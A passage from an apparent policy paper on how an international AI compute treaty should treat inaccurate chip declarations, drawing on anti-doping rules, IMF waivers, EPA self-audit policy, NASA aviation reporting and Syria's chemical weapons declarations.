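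Honest states' costs therefore fall by 90%, while the deterrent weakens by only 30%. If the hidden chips are worth 20 to the state in each reporting period, the penalty is still just enough to deter it. If they are worth 40, the penalty would have to be about 190 to deter it, compared with 140 when no explanation is possible.

Letting states explain also makes the findings more reliable. If one state in twenty is dishonest, about 58% of flags fall on honest states, but only about 17% of the flags left unexplained do, so an unexplained discrepancy easily meets Carlson's more-likely-than-not test.

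The result depends heavily on honest states being able to explain their false alarms. If they could explain only half of them, about half of the findings would be against innocent states, and the council could infer very little from an unexplained gap. That could easily happen in the first years of an agreement, when many records are missing. When the error is in the secretariat's own estimate, the state will need a physical count to clear itself. The figures are also based on the assumption that one state in twenty is hiding chips. If it were one in a hundred, half of the findings would be wrong even if honest states could explain 90% of their false alarms.

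The drafter should therefore phase in the presumption. For the first year or two, an unexplained discrepancy could lead only to an inspection, while the secretariat learned what share of the discrepancies that turned out to be innocent states could explain. The secretariat would apply the full presumption once that share was high.

If a dishonest state could explain away 60% of its flags, its expected penalty would fall to 12.4, and it would gain by hiding chips worth 20. The secretariat can make forgery harder by checking both ends of a transaction. If a state claims to have exported 12,000 chips, the importing state's declaration should include them, and inspectors can look for the serial numbers there. This check does not work if the chips supposedly went to a country outside the agreement, so the treaty could require stronger evidence for those exports.

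### Athletes who are not where they said they would be

Anti-doping rules apply a presumption of negligence to people who must keep filing accurate information. Under the World Anti-Doping Code that took effect in 2021, leading athletes must report each quarter where they will be, including an hour each day when a tester can find them. An athlete who files wrong information or misses a test has a "whereabouts failure". Three failures within twelve months are a violation, even if there is no evidence that the athlete took drugs.

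The anti-doping body must first show that the athlete knew about the duty and did not comply with it. For a missed test, it must also show that the tester made a reasonable attempt to find the athlete. The rules then presume that the athlete was negligent, and the athlete can rebut this only by showing that no negligence of theirs contributed to the failure. The normal ban is two years, and a tribunal can reduce it to one if the athlete was less at fault.

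The American sprinter Christian Coleman's case shows how the verifier's conduct can affect the penalty. He already had two failures when a tester came to his home in December 2019 and he was out shopping. The Court of Arbitration for Sport held in 2021 that he should have been on high alert, but it cut his ban from two years to 18 months, partly because the tester had not phoned him. The rules did not require a call, but other testers usually made one, and he could have got home in time. Similarly, if a secretariat normally sends a reminder before a deadline but forgets to, a state that misses the deadline will probably seem less at fault.

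The requirement for three failures protects honest people from bad luck. With a margin of 20,000 chips and independent errors, an honest state has only a 0.3% chance of two or more false alarms in a year, and about a 0.005% chance of three or more. But the requirement also protects small concealments. A state hiding 15,000 chips would exceed the margin at least twice in 36% of years, but at least three times in only 9%. A state hiding 40,000 would almost certainly exceed it three times, but the third flag would come six months after the first, leaving plenty of time for a prohibited training run.

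So counting failures suits late reports, missing fields and small gaps better than it suits a large unexplained stock of chips. Under the anti-doping rules, a repeat of the same failure normally counts only after the athlete has received notice of the previous one, and this rule is worth copying in any case. With the same rule in a compute agreement, a ministry that counts its chips a week before the inspectors do could change its counting date after the first notice, before it collected several flags for the same mistake.

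The presumption of negligence is also fairer to an athlete than to a government, because an athlete knows where she is, while a ministry depends on reports from hundreds of companies. A state should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that it carried out the checks the treaty requires, even if one of those companies deceived it.

### What the IMF does about wrong numbers

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) separates the finding from the penalty more clearly. It lends in instalments, which it calls purchases, and a country often has to meet targets before it can draw the next one, such as a ceiling on government borrowing or a minimum level of foreign reserves. If the country draws an instalment based on figures that later prove wrong, and it had missed a target, the IMF treats the instalment as a "noncomplying purchase", whether officials lied or a clerk made a mistake.

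The consequence is more flexible. The IMF can require the country to repay the instalment early, or its Executive Board can grant a waiver if the deviation was minor or temporary, or if the country has since taken other measures to meet the programme's goals. In 2006 the IMF added an easier procedure for deviations too small to affect its judgement of the programme.

Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, which sets out members' general duty to supply data, also requires the IMF to consider the "varying ability of members to furnish the data requested". A poor country that cannot produce quarterly accounts is therefore not in breach in the same way as one that can but will not. Argentina was able to produce accurate inflation figures, as private economists did. The IMF censured it in February 2013 for failing to correct its official figures, which economists had distrusted since 2007,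 and lifted the censure in November 2016 after a new government had overhauled the statistics. A similar delay would be more serious for compute declarations, because a state could use undeclared compute to train a model in secret.

The IMF's waivers depend mostly on how much the error mattered and whether the country has put things right, rather than on fault. Early repayment is not much of a punishment either, since it mainly takes back money that the country should not have received. A compute treaty could also take back the benefit of an error. If a state was allowed to import 10,000 chips because it had understated its existing stock, it would have to give up 10,000 chips or leave them switched off, however innocent the error was. Any penalty on top of that would depend on fault.

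The grading could start from the anti-doping presumption. Suppose an unexplained discrepancy carries a default penalty of 100, which falls to 25 if the state shows that it took reasonable care and rises to 300 if the secretariat proves intent. Assume that the secretariat proves intent in one in five findings against a state that is hiding chips, and that such a state manages to appear careful in another one in five. An honest state can show care in four out of five findings that come from random errors, and in half of those that come from a large blunder. A blunder makes the declaration itself wrong, so an innocent explanation can reduce the penalty but not prevent the finding.

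| Expected penalty per report | Strict rule, no explanation | Presumed breach, flat penalty of 100 | Presumed breach, graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hiding 15,000 chips | 31 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| Honest state, random errors only | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Honest state that also makes one large blunder in 100 reports | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

On these assumptions, grading penalties by fault restores more than half of the deterrence lost by letting states explain, and it penalizes honest states less than either alternative does. The rates are guesses, but the direction of the result doesn't depend much on them, because the heaviest penalty falls on conduct that honest states rarely appear to have engaged in. The result would reverse if the secretariat often mistook confusion for intent, because honest states would then face the penalty of 300.

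Scaling the penalty to fault also brings back the argument about motives that a strict finding was supposed to avoid. The argument does less damage at this stage, because the finding, the correction and any extra inspections can go ahead while lawyers dispute the size of the penalty. But the finding itself can harm a state, as South Korea's efforts to avoid one in 2004 suggest. The treaty could reduce this harm by calling a case like the forgotten warehouse an "inaccurate declaration" and reserving "concealment" for a proven plan to deceive.

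### When the explanation is a secret

A state with an innocent explanation may have a good reason not to give it, though everything so far assumes that it will. The 12,000 missing chips might be in a military data centre whose location the government is hiding from its rivals, or at a company that is hiding the size of its next model from competitors. A rule that treats silence as an admission would then put an honest state in breach for keeping a legitimate secret.

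Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this problem fundamental to arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rivals could use the information to attack it. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and states keep arming even though an agreement would leave them all better off. One of their cases is Iraq, which secretly destroyed much of its chemical and biological arsenal after the 1991 Gulf War without keeping proper records, and could not later account for the weapons to UN inspectors. The inspectors had good reason to doubt Iraq because it had repeatedly lied to them. Saddam Hussein also reportedly did not want to appear weak to Iran. American investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Blix, who by then led the UN inspections, had warned that nobody should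 conclude that weapons existed merely because they were unaccounted for.

Compute has the same difficulty in a milder form. The address of a cluster is useful to anyone planning to sabotage it, and rivals can use a list of its chips to estimate roughly what it can train. How much an explanation could harm the state also depends on who will hear it. The IAEA template forbids the agency to pass on what it learns to any state, except for specific information that the Board needs. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must protect secrets, but it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A third country that explained its missing chips to the technical body would therefore be explaining them to both governments, and might well prefer to say nothing. A drafter who wants states to explain should let them answer to a small technical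 staff that reports only its conclusion to governments.

A state can sometimes reveal quite little. To account for 12,000 chips, it might hand over 12,000 serial numbers of about 20 characters each, or roughly 240 kilobytes. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, more than three million times as much. Baker and colleagues suggest that automated compliance tests should ideally report only whether a state has complied, and release more detail only if the answer is unclear. They warn that even kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm. A plain list of serial numbers carries much less of that risk, because inspectors can match it against the manufacturer's records, but it still shows which chip models the state owns.

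A state can also keep the documents on its own premises. Paragraph 8 of the nuclear template allows this for especially sensitive design information, provided that inspectors can examine it there and it stays available for them to look at again. For compute, officials could show inspectors the invoices for a military cluster in a closed room and let them take away only the total. To guard against documents invented after the query, the state could file a cryptographic hash of its records with each declaration. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The hash reveals almost nothing about the records if the state adds random data before calculating it. Inspectors can use it to confirm that the documents existed when the state filed the declaration, but not that they were true.

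Inspectors who need to see the chips can use more or less intrusive methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective but invasive. It rates remote video inspection, and video tours in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera, as moderately effective and somewhat less invasive. A state could choose a video tour first and accept a visit only if the tour left doubts. To check what the chips did, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that verifiers would not need to monitor each chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections usable now, though labour-intensive. It also quotes a judgement that the most demanding audits, meant to catch active deception,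 are not yet feasible. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people checking lists and using cameras.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a version of this called "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host state may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers or limit inspectors to rooms that the inspectors choose at random. If the state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the evidence that managed access works against a determined cheat comes from exercises rather than real disputes.

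Military sites will need special treatment, but they cannot be exempt. The IAEA told North Korea that calling a site military did not protect it from inspection, and offered arrangements to limit the security risk as long as inspectors could still take samples. Paragraph 14 of the template is more lenient about nuclear material in permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors. The state can withdraw that material from inspection but must tell the agency the total quantity, without revealing anything classified about how the military uses it. Copying this for chips would protect military secrets but leave a stock of uninspected chips that could be used for a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues instead allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive data centres. They admit that other states may see this as unfair.

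A dishonest state will claim secrecy too, so the claim can't end the inquiry. The best test is what the state offers instead. Carlson notes that a state may have good reasons, such as a serious safety problem, to keep inspectors out of a site for a time, and that it refuses cooperation only when it makes no good-faith effort to satisfy the agency by other means. A government that won't reveal the missing chips' address but will show their serial numbers in a closed room has answered the query. If it rejects the closed room, the video tour and every other arrangement, the council can, without claiming to know where the chips are, find that it broke its duty to cooperate, as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea.

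## Keeping honest mistakes from being hidden

Officials will find many errors themselves, months after filing, before the secretariat has sent a query or anyone else outside the ministry suspects a mistake. Suppose a ministry has declared 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and a clerk then discovers that it overlooked a cloud company's return for another 15,000. The other parties would like the ministry to correct the declaration, but whether it does will depend largely on the consequences of admitting the error.

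### When it pays to own up

A ministry that stays silent pays a penalty only if somebody finds the error, whereas one that corrects its declaration pays for certain. If the government cares only about the expected penalty, it will correct the error when

r < p × F

Here r is the penalty for self-correction, p the chance of discovery and F the full penalty. An omission of 15,000 chips has a 31% chance of exceeding the 20,000 margin in any one report, so with a full penalty of 100 silence costs 31. If the treaty charges 100 for an error however it comes to light, the ministry will keep quiet. If it charges less than 31 for a self-correction, the ministry will do better by owning up. (The exact threshold is nearer 29, because a state with a correct declaration still faces 2.3 in false alarms.)

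The ministry should have to correct the omission in this example even though it is smaller than the error margin. The margin allows for uncertainty in counting, and once the clerk has found the return, those 15,000 chips are no longer uncertain. If a state could knowingly leave out anything below the margin, it would treat the margin as an allowance for secret hardware.

The fault standard changes the cost of silence because it changes how often a flag leads to a penalty. The rates of proof and explanation assumed for the earlier cases give these figures:

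| Rule | Expected cost of silence per report |
|---|---|
| Strict duty, no explanation possible | 31 |
| Presumed breach, penalty graded by fault | 27.1 |
| Presumed breach, flat penalty | 21.7 |
| Negligence, proved in three of five flagged cases | 18.6 |
| Intent, proved in one of five flagged cases | 6.2 |

A self-correction penalty of 10 would therefore give the ministry reason to correct its declaration under every rule except the one that requires intent. Under a fault-based rule, a careful ministry should pay nothing to correct an innocent mistake, because the mistake was never a breach. A careless ministry, however, would reveal by correcting the mistake that it never compared the company's return with its purchase invoices. Without a discount, it would pay 100 to avoid an expected penalty of 18.6.

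A fault-based duty also has to continue after the filing date. If fault under the treaty depends only on what officials knew when they signed the declaration, a ministry whose clerk later discovers an error can stay silent without penalty.

The embarrassment of a public finding also makes silence more attractive than the formula implies. South Korea lobbied hard to avoid that embarrassment in 2004. If the ministry values the loss of face at 25, a penalty of 10 is already too high. The secretariat could reduce the embarrassment by keeping small corrections confidential and publishing only yearly totals.

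The other is that the ministry could correct the figure without admitting the mistake, by including the 15,000 chips in its next declaration as if it had just bought them. To prevent this, the treaty should require each declaration to start from the previous total and list every purchase, transfer and destroyed chip since then. The ministry would then need false purchase records for all 15,000 chips to hide the oversight.

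### A discount that doesn't make cheating cheaper

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a lower penalty for people who confess need not weaken deterrence. They added self-reporting to a standard economic model in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. In that model, the authority can charge people who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they would face on average if they stayed silent.

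In the compute example, that means charging a state that confesses just under 31. A state deciding whether to hide 15,000 chips then expects to pay about 31 whether it later confesses or not, so hiding them is no more attractive than before. But the secretariat no longer has to search for chips that states have reported. Confessing also lets a state replace the risk of a 100 penalty with a smaller, certain one, which has some value to any government that dislikes risk.

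The argument assumes that the parties know what they have done, that their reports are true, and that the authority keeps its promise of a lower penalty. It also assumes that the authority keeps looking for those who stay silent, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to report. A compute agreement may not satisfy these assumptions. A ministry that depends on hundreds of companies often doesn't know whether its declaration is right. It may also admit to 15,000 chips while hiding another 40,000.

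The result also does not justify every discount, however large. Suppose a state values 15,000 secret chips at 20 per quarter. If the penalty for self-correction is 10, the state could use the chips for most of the quarter, file a "correction" before the secretariat finishes its comparison, and still gain overall. If the penalty is 30, it would do better to declare the chips from the start. A drafter who wanted only to deter this trick would set the penalty close to 31, but that would leave honest ministries with little reason to look for their own mistakes.

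### Deciding whether to look

Before a ministry can report an error, it has to find it. Assume that there is a 20% chance that a declaration omits 15,000 chips, and that an audit would certainly reveal the omission. Under the strict rule, with a self-correction penalty of 10, the audit is worth

0.2 × (31 − 10) = 4.2

per report. The ministry will pay for the audit if it costs less than that. With a self-correction penalty of 30 the audit would be worth only 0.2, and with no penalty it would be worth 6.2.

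A state that looks for mistakes in its own declarations can also end up worse off. Jennifer Arlen, an American law professor, described this problem in 1994 for companies that are criminally liable for what their employees do. A company that monitors its staff will prevent some crimes, but it will also produce evidence of others that prosecutors can use against it. Under strict liability, it may therefore monitor too little. Her remedy was to make the company's fine depend on how well it had monitored.

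Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, analysed the same problem for pollution, where a company may not know it is breaking the law until it pays someone to check. They describe a costly review by the Coors Brewing Company, which found that beer spilled at its plant in Golden, Colorado, was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado's health department would never have known about the emissions otherwise, but it sought more than $1 million in fines on the basis of Coors's disclosure.

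In their model, an investigation creates documents and potential whistleblowers, which raise the chance that the regulator will discover any violation the company leaves unfixed. Suppose an audit similarly raises the chance of discovering the 15,000 chips from 31% to 50%. If the treaty gives no discount for self-correction, the ministry will stay silent about any error it finds, and the audit will raise its expected penalty by 19 when there is an error. Since one report in five has an error, the ministry loses an average of 3.8 per report, before the auditors' fees.

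A discount can also fail if the drafter bases it on the wrong probability. With a self-correction penalty of 40, a ministry that had already done the audit would confess, because silence would cost it 50. But a ministry that had not done the audit would expect to pay only 31 if it stayed ignorant, so it would never order one. The penalty has to be low enough to persuade a state that hasn't yet audited to do so. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that switching from strict liability to negligence solves only part of this problem. Negligence spares companies from paying for harms that would cost too much to fix, but they still undervalue discovering harms they ought to fix.

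A knowledge standard makes ignorance the safest choice. A ministry that never audits its returns never learns about the missing chips, so it is never in breach. If it does audit and finds the error, it must either report it and take a penalty of 10, or hide it and risk a penalty for knowing concealment. When knowledge is as hard to prove as intent, hiding the error carries an expected loss of 6.2, and auditing leaves the ministry worse off by 1.2 on average. If the audit file makes knowledge easy to prove, the ministry will report the error, and the average loss from auditing is 2. Removing the penalty for corrections reduces that loss to zero, which still gives the ministry no reason to hire auditors.

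One of the remedies that Pfaff and Sanchirico propose is to make the fine depend on how the regulator found the violation. In their example, the regulator catches 30% of violators that have investigated themselves and 15% of those that have not. It finds a revealing document in 70% of the cases it catches in the first group and 20% in the second. If the fine is low when there was such a document and high when there wasn't, both groups can face the same expected fine, so a company loses nothing by investigating. The fines that achieve this are one and a third times the harm and eight times the harm. (The paper gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its own probabilities require one and a third.)

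Protecting audits conflicts with a knowledge standard, which treats the document that reveals an error as proof of guilt. A compute agreement could reconcile the two with a deadline. For three weeks after an audit ends, the secretariat could not use the audit file as evidence that officials knew about an error. If the ministry had not reported the error by then, the secretariat could use the file without restriction.

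Another of their proposals, "inverse negligence", in effect penalises avoidable ignorance by adding a fine when the regulator finds a harm that the company would have fixed if it had investigated. This suits chip counts well, because adding a forgotten cluster to a declaration costs almost nothing. If a routine comparison of returns and invoices would have revealed the 15,000 chips, the ministry that skipped the comparison would pay more. The simplest version makes regular audits compulsory and treats a missing audit as a breach in itself, which gives a state a reason to look for errors even under a knowledge standard.

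### What American companies chose to confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a large disclosure programme, called the Audit Policy, since 1995. The policy divides a fine into the money the company saved by breaking the rules and a punitive part based on the violation's gravity. The EPA can waive the whole punitive part if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, or 75% of it if the company found the violation another way. The company must report the violation within 21 days (10 days before a revision in 2000), correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent another. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

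By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined what the companies had disclosed by comparing 137 cases under the policy, containing about 3,400 violations, with the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases from 1994 to 1999.

| | Audit Policy cases | Ordinary administrative cases |
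|---|---|---|
| Share of violations that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.7% |
| Mean fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 |

Companies had mostly reported paperwork failures and rarely pollution. The telephone company GTE, for example, reported 600 violations at 314 sites, and 511 of them were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

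This is still encouraging for a compute agreement, because an inaccurate declaration is itself a reporting failure, and the Audit Policy seems to have been good at getting those disclosed. A prohibited training run is more like pollution, and the American record gives little reason to expect states to confess to one.

How the discount works may explain part of this pattern. Because the EPA still collects the money a company saved by breaking the rules, Pfaff and Sanchirico calculate that confessing saves a company money only if the waived share of the fine is larger than the chance of escaping detection. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing the forms, and the punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million, so the waived share was 98%. A company that had saved millions by not installing a filter would gain much less from confessing.

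The same would happen if a compute treaty took back whatever a state had gained from its error, such as permission to import extra chips. Call that gain B. A silent state gives it up only if someone finds the error, while a state that corrects itself gives it up for certain. The condition for reporting under the strict rule becomes

r < 31 − 0.69 × B

If the gain is worth 20, the state will report its error only if the penalty for self-correction is below about 17. If the gain is worth 45 or more, the state will not report even with no penalty. The treaty should still require the state to give up the gain, but the secretariat will have to find the most profitable errors itself.

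Pfaff and Sanchirico also suspect that some companies confessed to trivial violations to draw attention away from serious ones, although they could not test this. Such companies might have gained fewer inspections. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) found that regulators inspected facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act less after those facilities had disclosed a violation, particularly if they already had good records. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found the same reduction among facilities that handle hazardous waste, but those with poor records benefited more.

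Toffel and Short also found that facilities had better compliance records after disclosing. The facilities may have behaved better, but inspectors also record fewer violations when they visit less often or are more lenient with a facility that has cooperated. This second possibility matters more for chips than for batteries. If a state could reduce its inspections by reporting 200 forgotten chips at a university, it could easily protect a hidden cluster. A correction should therefore lower the penalty but not change the inspection schedule.

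The secretariat also shouldn't expect to manage with fewer inspectors. Toffel and Short describe earlier research in which facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected or prosecuted them, and Stafford reports that facilities facing frequent inspections disclosed more. Not all the evidence supports this link, but the formula predicts it. If the chance of discovery fell from 31% to 5%, a self-correction penalty of 10 would not persuade anyone to come forward.

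### Pilots who report themselves

Since the 1970s, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before analysing the reports. If the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, learns of a violation in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, and the pilot has no other violation on record from the previous five years.

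NASA has received well over a million of these reports, so people in aviation evidently trust the arrangement. It is much harder to say whether the arrangement has made flying safer. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that, almost three decades after the arrangement began, the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring its effectiveness.

The pilots' programme separates the finding from the penalty, and it has one body receive confessions and another punish. A technical secretariat could copy both features by having one office receive corrections and another propose penalties. It could not offer a state anonymity, because other governments would easily guess which state had just found 15,000 chips. But it could tell every party about common mistakes without naming the states that made them. If one ministry found it had left out chips held as spares,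 several others would probably find they had done the same.

### Syria's amended declarations

A system that welcomes corrections can also help a lying state. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of US air strikes, soon after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which foreign ships took out of the country for destruction.

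The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, soon found gaps. In 2014 it set up a team to examine them, and Syria declared a previously omitted plant for making the poison ricin. By mid-2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. Many amendments followed questions from inspectors, whose samples and documents contradicted the previous version. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and settled only seven. One issue concerned a plant that Syria said it had never used for chemical weapons, though the inspectors had evidence that Syria had produced nerve agents there.

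Investigators blamed the Syrian air force for sarin attacks in 2017, long after the government had supposedly given up its whole stockpile. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions. Syria did not, and in April 2021, more than seven years after its first incomplete declaration, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended its voting rights.

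Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in 2025, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites beyond those Syria had declared might have been involved in chemical weapons work. A complete inventory could take until well after 2026 because there are so many sites to check and some were damaged in the civil war.

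Syria amended its declaration seventeen times in less than eight years, or about two times a year. An honest ministry that relies on hundreds of companies could easily make that many corrections, so the number alone did not prove bad faith. The timing was more revealing, because Syria tended to admit things after inspectors had evidence of them. But the late admissions still gave the OPCW information, and Syria might have admitted nothing if every amendment had automatically brought the full penalty. Syria has since changed government, and new leaders have little reason to protect their predecessors' secrets, so a compute treaty could give an incoming government a fresh chance to correct old declarations without a penalty.

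### When corrections should count

Terms should be most generous at the start of the agreement, when definitions are untested and many records are missing. Corrections could be free in the first year. If penalties are also waived that year, officials will be tempted to leave the work until the last few weeks, so the charge for corrections could rise in steps, from nothing in the first six months to 5 in the next six and 10 after that. The free period should cover only chips that a state owned when it joined, because a ministry has no good excuse for losing track of chips bought after the rules took effect. Any chips the ministry adds should count against the state's limits at once.

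After that, a correction should earn the full discount only if the state files it before the secretariat asks about the error. If a state could still correct its declaration for a penalty of 10 after receiving a query, it would wait for the query. Queries come in 31% of reports, so its expected penalty would fall to 3.1. No state would correct anything early, and hiding chips would carry almost no penalty. Syria was in a similar position for years.

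A smaller discount can still apply after the secretariat's query. If the penalty for a late admission is 70, a state that waits loses 21.7 on average. That is more than the 10 it would lose by correcting the error early, and slightly more than the 20 that the hidden chips are worth in the example. Once asked, the state would still lose 30 less by admitting the error than by forging papers.

The notice should close the correction window only for the matter it describes. If the secretariat could block every correction by sending a vague letter about a state's "overall accuracy", an honest ministry would have no reason to keep looking for errors. But if the secretariat has told a state that sales records show it declared 12,000 chips too few, the state should not escape the consequences by then reporting those chips.

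For the same reason, the secretariat has to keep the earlier versions of each declaration. Every correction should record the old and new figures, the sites affected, the date officials found the error and how they found it. The log would show whether corrections came before or after queries, and whether they raised or lowered the declared figures. An honest ministry will sometimes discover that it declared too many chips, whereas a state slowly admitting to a hidden stock will only revise its count upward.

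Limits on repetition are harder to set. With a 20% chance of an error in each quarterly report, an honest state would need at least two corrections in 18% of years, and at least three in 2.7%. Many honest states would therefore exceed a limit of one discounted correction a year, but few would exceed a limit of two. The limit should be stricter when the cause is the same each time, because a ministry that forgets the same cloud company twice has not fixed the problem. The EPA and the FAA both withhold leniency from repeat offenders.

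### When the error is a training run

A discount for correcting a declaration should not cover a prohibited training run that the declaration left out. If it did, a government could train the model, accept the penalty of 10, and keep the model. Handing back import permits would not undo the training.

Compute violations also leave less time for reporting than environmental ones. The EPA gives companies 21 days to report a violation. In that time, 15,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations per second could reach 10^24 FLOP 27 times, taking about 19 hours each time. A state that finds such a run should have to stop it immediately and report it within a day or so, even if it needs several weeks to work out who was responsible.

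Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state that discovers a training run above the thresholds, through its own checks or otherwise, to report the run to the technical body and halt it. The run can resume only with the technical body's approval. The duty seems to cover runs above 10^22 FLOP, which need advance approval, as well as those above the outright limit of 10^24 FLOP.

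The duty covers only what a government "discovers", so a government that never checks its data centres has nothing to report. The duty therefore needs an audit requirement. Neither Article IV nor the article on disputes provides for leniency to a state that reports, and under the draft, unauthorised development beyond the training limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. A government that reported a company's secret run would be supplying evidence for the most serious accusation in the agreement, so it might prefer to stop the run quietly without reporting it.

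A drafter could remove that fear without protecting the run by applying the presumption to whoever ordered the training, but not to a government that halted the run and reported it within the deadline. The company would still face punishment at home, and the technical body would take control of the model. A government that had ordered the run itself would gain nothing by confessing except whatever credit the other parties chose to give it.

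Some overruns near the lower threshold should be treated more leniently. If a developer expected a run to take 8 × 10^21 FLOP, but a hardware failure forced it to repeat enough of the work to pass 10^22, the technical body might well have approved the run if asked. The government should be able to correct that mistake on the same terms as a warehouse it forgot to declare, provided that it stops the run while it waits for the body's answer.

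## How the fault standard affects who joins and who stays

A government can avoid every penalty in the agreement by staying out of it, and arms control treaties usually let members leave at a few months' notice. The fault standard therefore has to be tolerable for honest governments while still penalizing dishonest ones. A state may refuse a rule that heavily punishes innocent errors if it expects to make them, or one that lets cheats escape punishment if it expects its rivals to cheat.

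### What a government gains and loses by joining

A government that cares only about expected costs and benefits will join if

R > C + D + E

Here R is the value of the extra restraint that other states show because this one has joined. C is the burden of compliance, including the computing the state gives up and the staff it needs to keep its records. D is the harm from disclosure, such as rivals learning secrets from inspections, and E is the penalties the state expects to pay even though it is honest.

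Under the strict rule with no chance to explain, E is about 9 a year from random errors alone (2.3 for each quarterly report). One large blunder in every hundred reports raises it to about 13. In the same units, 15,000 hidden chips were worth 80 a year to a dishonest state, so E is unlikely to be the largest cost or benefit of membership. It matters most to a state whose other costs and benefits nearly balance.

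Suppose such a state values the others' restraint at 100 a year and puts the burdens of compliance and disclosure at 45 each. Its rivals would gain 20 per quarter from hiding 15,000 chips. If the secretariat has to prove intent, their expected penalty is only 6.2, so they will hide the chips. The state then loses, say, half the restraint it hoped for.

| Rule | Others' restraint | Compliance and disclosure | Penalties on the honest state | Net gain from joining |
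|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no explanation | 100 | 90 | 13 | −3 |
| Presumed breach, graded penalty | 100 | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| Proof of intent | 50 | 90 | 0.1 | −40 |

The values in the table are invented, but they show a real asymmetry. A more lenient rule can save this state at most 13 a year, whereas a rule that fails to deter its rivals can deprive it of nearly all the benefit it joined for. Leniency attracts members only if it reduces the penalties on honest states without greatly weakening the deterrent to concealment.

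Yearly averages probably understate how much governments dislike the strict rule, because a minister who has to defend the treaty in parliament may care more about a single wrongful finding. Over ten years of quarterly reports, an honest state that can never explain a gap has a 60% chance of at least one such finding. If it can explain nine in ten false alarms, the chance falls to 9%.

R is also smaller than it first appears, because a state can benefit from some of the others' restraint without joining. If a country with two data centres signs, the United States and China will hardly change their plans. Such a country's main reason to join may be a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders, such as the right to buy advanced chips. If membership brings that right, even a fairly harsh accuracy rule may not keep the country out.

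### Chip-rich powers, hosts and states with weak records

For a country that leads in AI, the fault standard may not matter. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance. Daley thinks both could want such warnings if neither expects a small lead to last. But if a large enough lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader gains nothing by warning its rival, and a more lenient accuracy rule wouldn't persuade it to join.

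A leading power that is willing to negotiate will probably want a strict rule for its rivals and a forgiving one for itself. It can't have both, and governments sometimes soften their demands when they realise this. During the Cold War, the United States pressed the Soviet Union to accept intrusive inspections, but retreated from the demand when the Soviets agreed to almost unlimited on-site inspection in 1987. A power with thousands of privately owned data centres would have a similar reason to reconsider a strict duty once it worked out how often its own declarations would breach it.

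Countries that host foreign-owned data centres earn money from the buildings, but the best records belong to a foreign company, which may rent the chips to customers in a third country. Under a strict duty, Malaysia would be responsible for the 50,000 chips that seemed to be missing from one Singaporean company's sites, whatever that company had told it. Malaysia might reasonably decide that the agreement put its data-centre business at risk to settle a dispute between two larger powers.

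The larger powers still need the hosts. Daley points out that a working agreement would depend on other states with relevant chips, cloud services and capacity for distributed training. If a host stays out, developers can move their hidden work there. The drafter could make the duty easier to accept by dividing it. The host would answer for the number of chips in its buildings, which its officials can count, and the owner's home country would answer for purchase and customer records. The secretariat could then compare the two declarations. Hosts would still have to accept inspections, because cheating would be nearly as easy in a host that provides only paperwork as in one that never joined.

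States with weak records have the most to fear from a strict duty, and they often gain little from the agreement compared with other members. Their mistakes matter little while they own few chips, so the other members can be patient with them, much as the IMF allows for members' varying ability to supply data. But the drafter cannot assume that a state with few chips today will still have few in two years.

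### Is most non-compliance innocent?

How lenient an agreement can safely be depends on why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states rarely break them by deliberate calculation. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically, but say the same of the realist view that states keep their promises only when it suits them. They adopt it as a working assumption, partly because governments put great effort into negotiating treaties and partly because officials follow established rules by habit.

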